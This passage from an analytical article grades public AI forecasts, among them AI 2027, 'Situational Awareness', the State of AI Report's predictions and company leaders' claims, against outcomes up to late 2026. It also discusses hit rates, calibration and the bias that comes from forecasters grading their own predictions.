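The first three rows add up to 27, or 51% of the total. Leaving out the predictions that are emerging or not yet testable raises the share to 87% (27 of 31), while counting only confirmed predictions lowers it to 26%. All of these percentages are compatible with a pace of 65%, because the count doesn't record how early or late each prediction is.

The tracker is more useful for comparing subjects than for giving an overall grade, which hides the differences between them. Most of the predicted advances in ability came later than forecast, but several of the predicted security developments came earlier. In the scenario, AI becomes very good at finding unknown software flaws in early 2027. Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of them about a year before that.

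The number of correct predictions also depends on how hard they were. An earlier tracker had reported 100% accuracy in mid-2025. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* objected that the predictions it had graded were very general, already true at publication, or as obvious as the claim that better AI agents are expensive. The February grading by AI 2027's authors has some of the same problem. They marked a long passage on how companies train models as correct, but noted that it was an easy prediction because it was already true. They did report one clear miss among the descriptive predictions, which was that the scenario puts the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, when the real lead was two months at most.

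### "Situational Awareness" after two years

In his June 2024 essay "Situational Awareness", former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted AGI by 2027 and a government project to build it. A scorecard published two years later grades eight of his main predictions.

| Prediction | Verdict in mid-2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outpaces college graduates at knowledge work by 2025 or 2026 | On track |
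| Computing power and algorithms each improve about threefold a year | On track |
| Investment heads towards a trillion dollars | On track, and faster than he predicted |
| Open models fade, which leaves the US with a lasting lead | Wrong |
| AI does the work of an AI researcher by 2027 | Open |
| The US government starts an AGI project by 2027 or 2028 | Open |
| An intelligence explosion in 2027–2029 | Too early |
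| Superintelligence gives a decisive advantage in the 2030s | Too early |

The three successful predictions are mostly about inputs and test scores, and the predictions that made the essay famous are still unsettled. Even the first verdict is based on benchmarks. Epoch AI's later trial, in which no model met the organisation's standard for its own employees, suggests a lower grade.

The one verdict of "wrong" depends on how a reader interprets the claim. The grader found that Chinese open models were only three to six months behind the best closed ones, and concluded that this refuted Aschenbrenner's argument that secrecy would protect an American lead. A commenter replied that the open models were still far behind and that investors clearly thought the closed ones had an advantage. The grader conceded that the margin wasn't huge, and had already said that Aschenbrenner was right on the narrower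 claim that the very best models would stay closed. The grader also stated in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row would change the verdict. Few scorecards include such a condition, which makes later disputes much easier to settle.

The date of grading also affected this result. The grader did not credit Aschenbrenner's rough projection of about $100 billion a year in AI revenue, because the highest estimate that spring was $60 billion. According to Todd's figures, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion by July.

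### Why a hit rate is not enough

Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report (2026) has the longest public record of this kind. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next year, which the editors grade in the following edition. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses, for a hit rate of 48%, or 57% with half credit for the partial ones. The editors never change the wording of a prediction and publish a reason for every verdict, so they can't drop failed predictions unnoticed.

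Most of the misses were about timing. For example, the report predicted in 2018 that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become part of the US–China trade war. The editors marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. With half credit included, the report scored 75% on what AI companies would do and 38% each on investment and geopolitics, though the last two scores come from only four predictions each.

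It is impossible to tell whether 48% is good because the report, like Lunt's list, gave no probabilities. The table treats all 69 forecasts as if the report had given them the same probability, and counts partial hits as misses.

| Probability attached to each | Hits to expect | Actual hits | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 | 33 | 0.28 |
| 50% | 34 or 35 | 33 | 0.25 |
| 80% | 55 | 33 | 0.35 |
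| 95% | 66 | 33 | 0.47 |

The same record would be well calibrated if each prediction had been made with 50% confidence, underconfident at 30% and terrible at 95%. The editors argue that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of their predictions concern unusual events, such as a particular acquisition collapsing. This is a fair point, and 33 hits would be impressive if an informed outsider had given each event a 20% chance, but nobody recorded outsiders' estimates at the time.

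A forecaster can also raise a hit rate by making easy predictions. If the report had added 30 certainties to its list, its hit rate would have risen from 48% to 64% without any gain in skill. Conversely, a forecaster who makes only bold claims will look worse than one who predicts that nothing unusual will happen.

Partial hits leave a lot to the grader's judgment. Of the ten predictions made in 2025, two were hits, five were partly right and three were misses. The hit rate for that year is 20% if partial hits count as misses and 70% if they count as hits. The editors grade the predictions themselves and advise readers to treat the partial verdicts with suspicion. They also say that every prediction is written to be checkable within about a year, but "AGI 2027", one of the nine now open, does not meet that standard.

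### Todd's comparison of forecasters

On 24 October, Todd compared several groups' forecasts with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that almost everybody had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters and the general public were furthest off, and AI experts did better. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. His rule of thumb is that what these leaders said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months.

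Most of Todd's evidence is the panel results described in the previous section. He adds that even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue. Its largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Todd also graded his own formal forecasts. Three were within the ranges he had given, and the two misses were much too slow. His revenue forecast for the end of 2026, $225 billion across the leading companies, may still turn out too high.

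Other evidence supports his ranking of experts above superforecasters, but suggests the gap was small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the two groups usually predict similar progress, and that when the groups disagree, experts tend to predict more.

His claim that almost everybody was too slow depends more on the period. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* graded the survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 and reported that the median forecasts looked pretty good.

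| Test | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 81% |

Two of these forecasts were too low, one was too high and one was almost exact. Forecasts for 2025 were therefore badly wrong about revenue but not about benchmarks. In Todd's comparison, most of the large misses on mathematics and programming are forecasts for the end of 2026 or later that AI had already passed.

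### Company leaders and sceptics

The panellists all answered the same questions, while company leaders mostly made remarks in interviews and essays, and critics remember the boldest ones. Here are some statements from both sides of the argument, with their dates.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Due | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI writes 90% of code | 2025 | Missed |
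| Sam Altman, OpenAI | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, though this is disputable |
| Elon Musk, xAI | AI is smarter than any human | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Anthropic, as a company | AI matches Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| A sceptic | AI cannot do four of a list of hard tasks | End of 2025 | Correct |
| Jessica Taylor | AI still fails at a certain word puzzle or an easy one like it | 2025 | Wrong |
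| Gary Marcus | A forecast of fast progress in mathematics is "pure fantasy" | No date | Contradicted |

The first three verdicts come from AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a site that tracks what it calls the loudest public predictions. Only one of its five settled forecasts, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, came true. Loud predictions are usually bold, so a 20% hit rate is weak evidence of what company leaders believe in general.

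Todd is right that all three leaders' predictions were too early, but it is harder to tell whether they were only slightly too early, because a missed deadline doesn't show how late the event will be. Musk's prediction is already almost a year overdue, and by mid-2026 he had moved his date for AGI to the end of this year. Whether Altman's came true depends on how its terms are defined. Todd counts it as a miss, but the AI Futures Project looked at the same events and rated a similar prediction in its own scenario as fairly accurate. That prediction was that specialised coding and research agents would begin to transform their professions in 2025, and the project cited Claude Code, which had reached $500 million a year in revenue by that September.

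Anthropic's prediction of AGI by early 2027 is the best test, because the company made it officially and defined what it meant. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes the prediction from a March 2025 submission to the US government and gives reasons to doubt it. The prediction covers disciplines including biology, engineering, mathematics and computer science. Recent proofs by AI make the mathematical part look plausible, but the rest looks unlikely by early 2027, because METR found that models still do badly at designing useful research and judging arguments.

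Todd's rule would not help much in grading Anthropic's prediction, because the rule allows anything from no delay to a threefold one. Early 2027 was about two years away when Anthropic made the prediction, and tripling that wait gives 2031. If the rule applies to forecasts that short, AGI in any year from 2027 to 2031 would confirm that company leaders were only a little too optimistic. Many people who dismiss the leaders' dates as hype expect AGI within that range.

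The sceptics have a mixed record too. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection of dated forecasts, judges that the first sceptic in the table was right, because AI could perhaps manage the reading-comprehension task but not four others on the list, which included reliably writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description. The collection also includes Taylor's 2023 prediction and her own verdict that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. Marcus was responding to Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, whom Todd names as one of the few people to foresee the recent progress in mathematics.

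Predictions that something will not happen within a year are usually safe, so sceptics should get less credit for being right about 2025 than the table suggests, and their misses should count more. In February, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a more interesting sceptical prediction, that reality would fall further behind the group's scenarios every year. So far, the August grade and the November estimate are both evidence against it.

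### Who grades and when

In *Everything I've Said About AI Since 2016*, Daniel Miessler warns that he is grading his own predictions and chose which ones to include, and that both inflate his score however honest he tries to be. Most of the grades in this section have at least one of these problems. *AI 2027*, the State of AI Report and Todd all graded their own predictions.

Self-grading does not seem to have raised *AI 2027*'s score much in February. Its authors chose a starting score for SWE-bench that made them look worse than either outside review did, and they preferred the averaging method that gave lower results. Outsiders can also repeat much of the work. The bigger problem is probably which forecasts get graded, as it was with Kokotajlo's 2021 story. *AI 2027* and "Situational Awareness" were both famous for predicting fast progress, which then happened. The State of AI Report avoids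 this problem by grading every prediction it has made since 2018.

Because most of these grades also cover the same 18 months or so, agreement between scorecards is weaker evidence than it looks, as with the tournament questions. The misses on mathematics and revenue are too large to blame on the graders, and they show that most forecasters underestimated progress in those areas in 2026. They are much weaker evidence about who will forecast the next few years best. At the end of 2025, the survey respondents looked roughly right about benchmarks, and events were moving about a third more slowly than in *AI 2027*. Less than a year later, similar forecasts for 2026 looked too slow, and one important measure was ahead of *AI 2027*.
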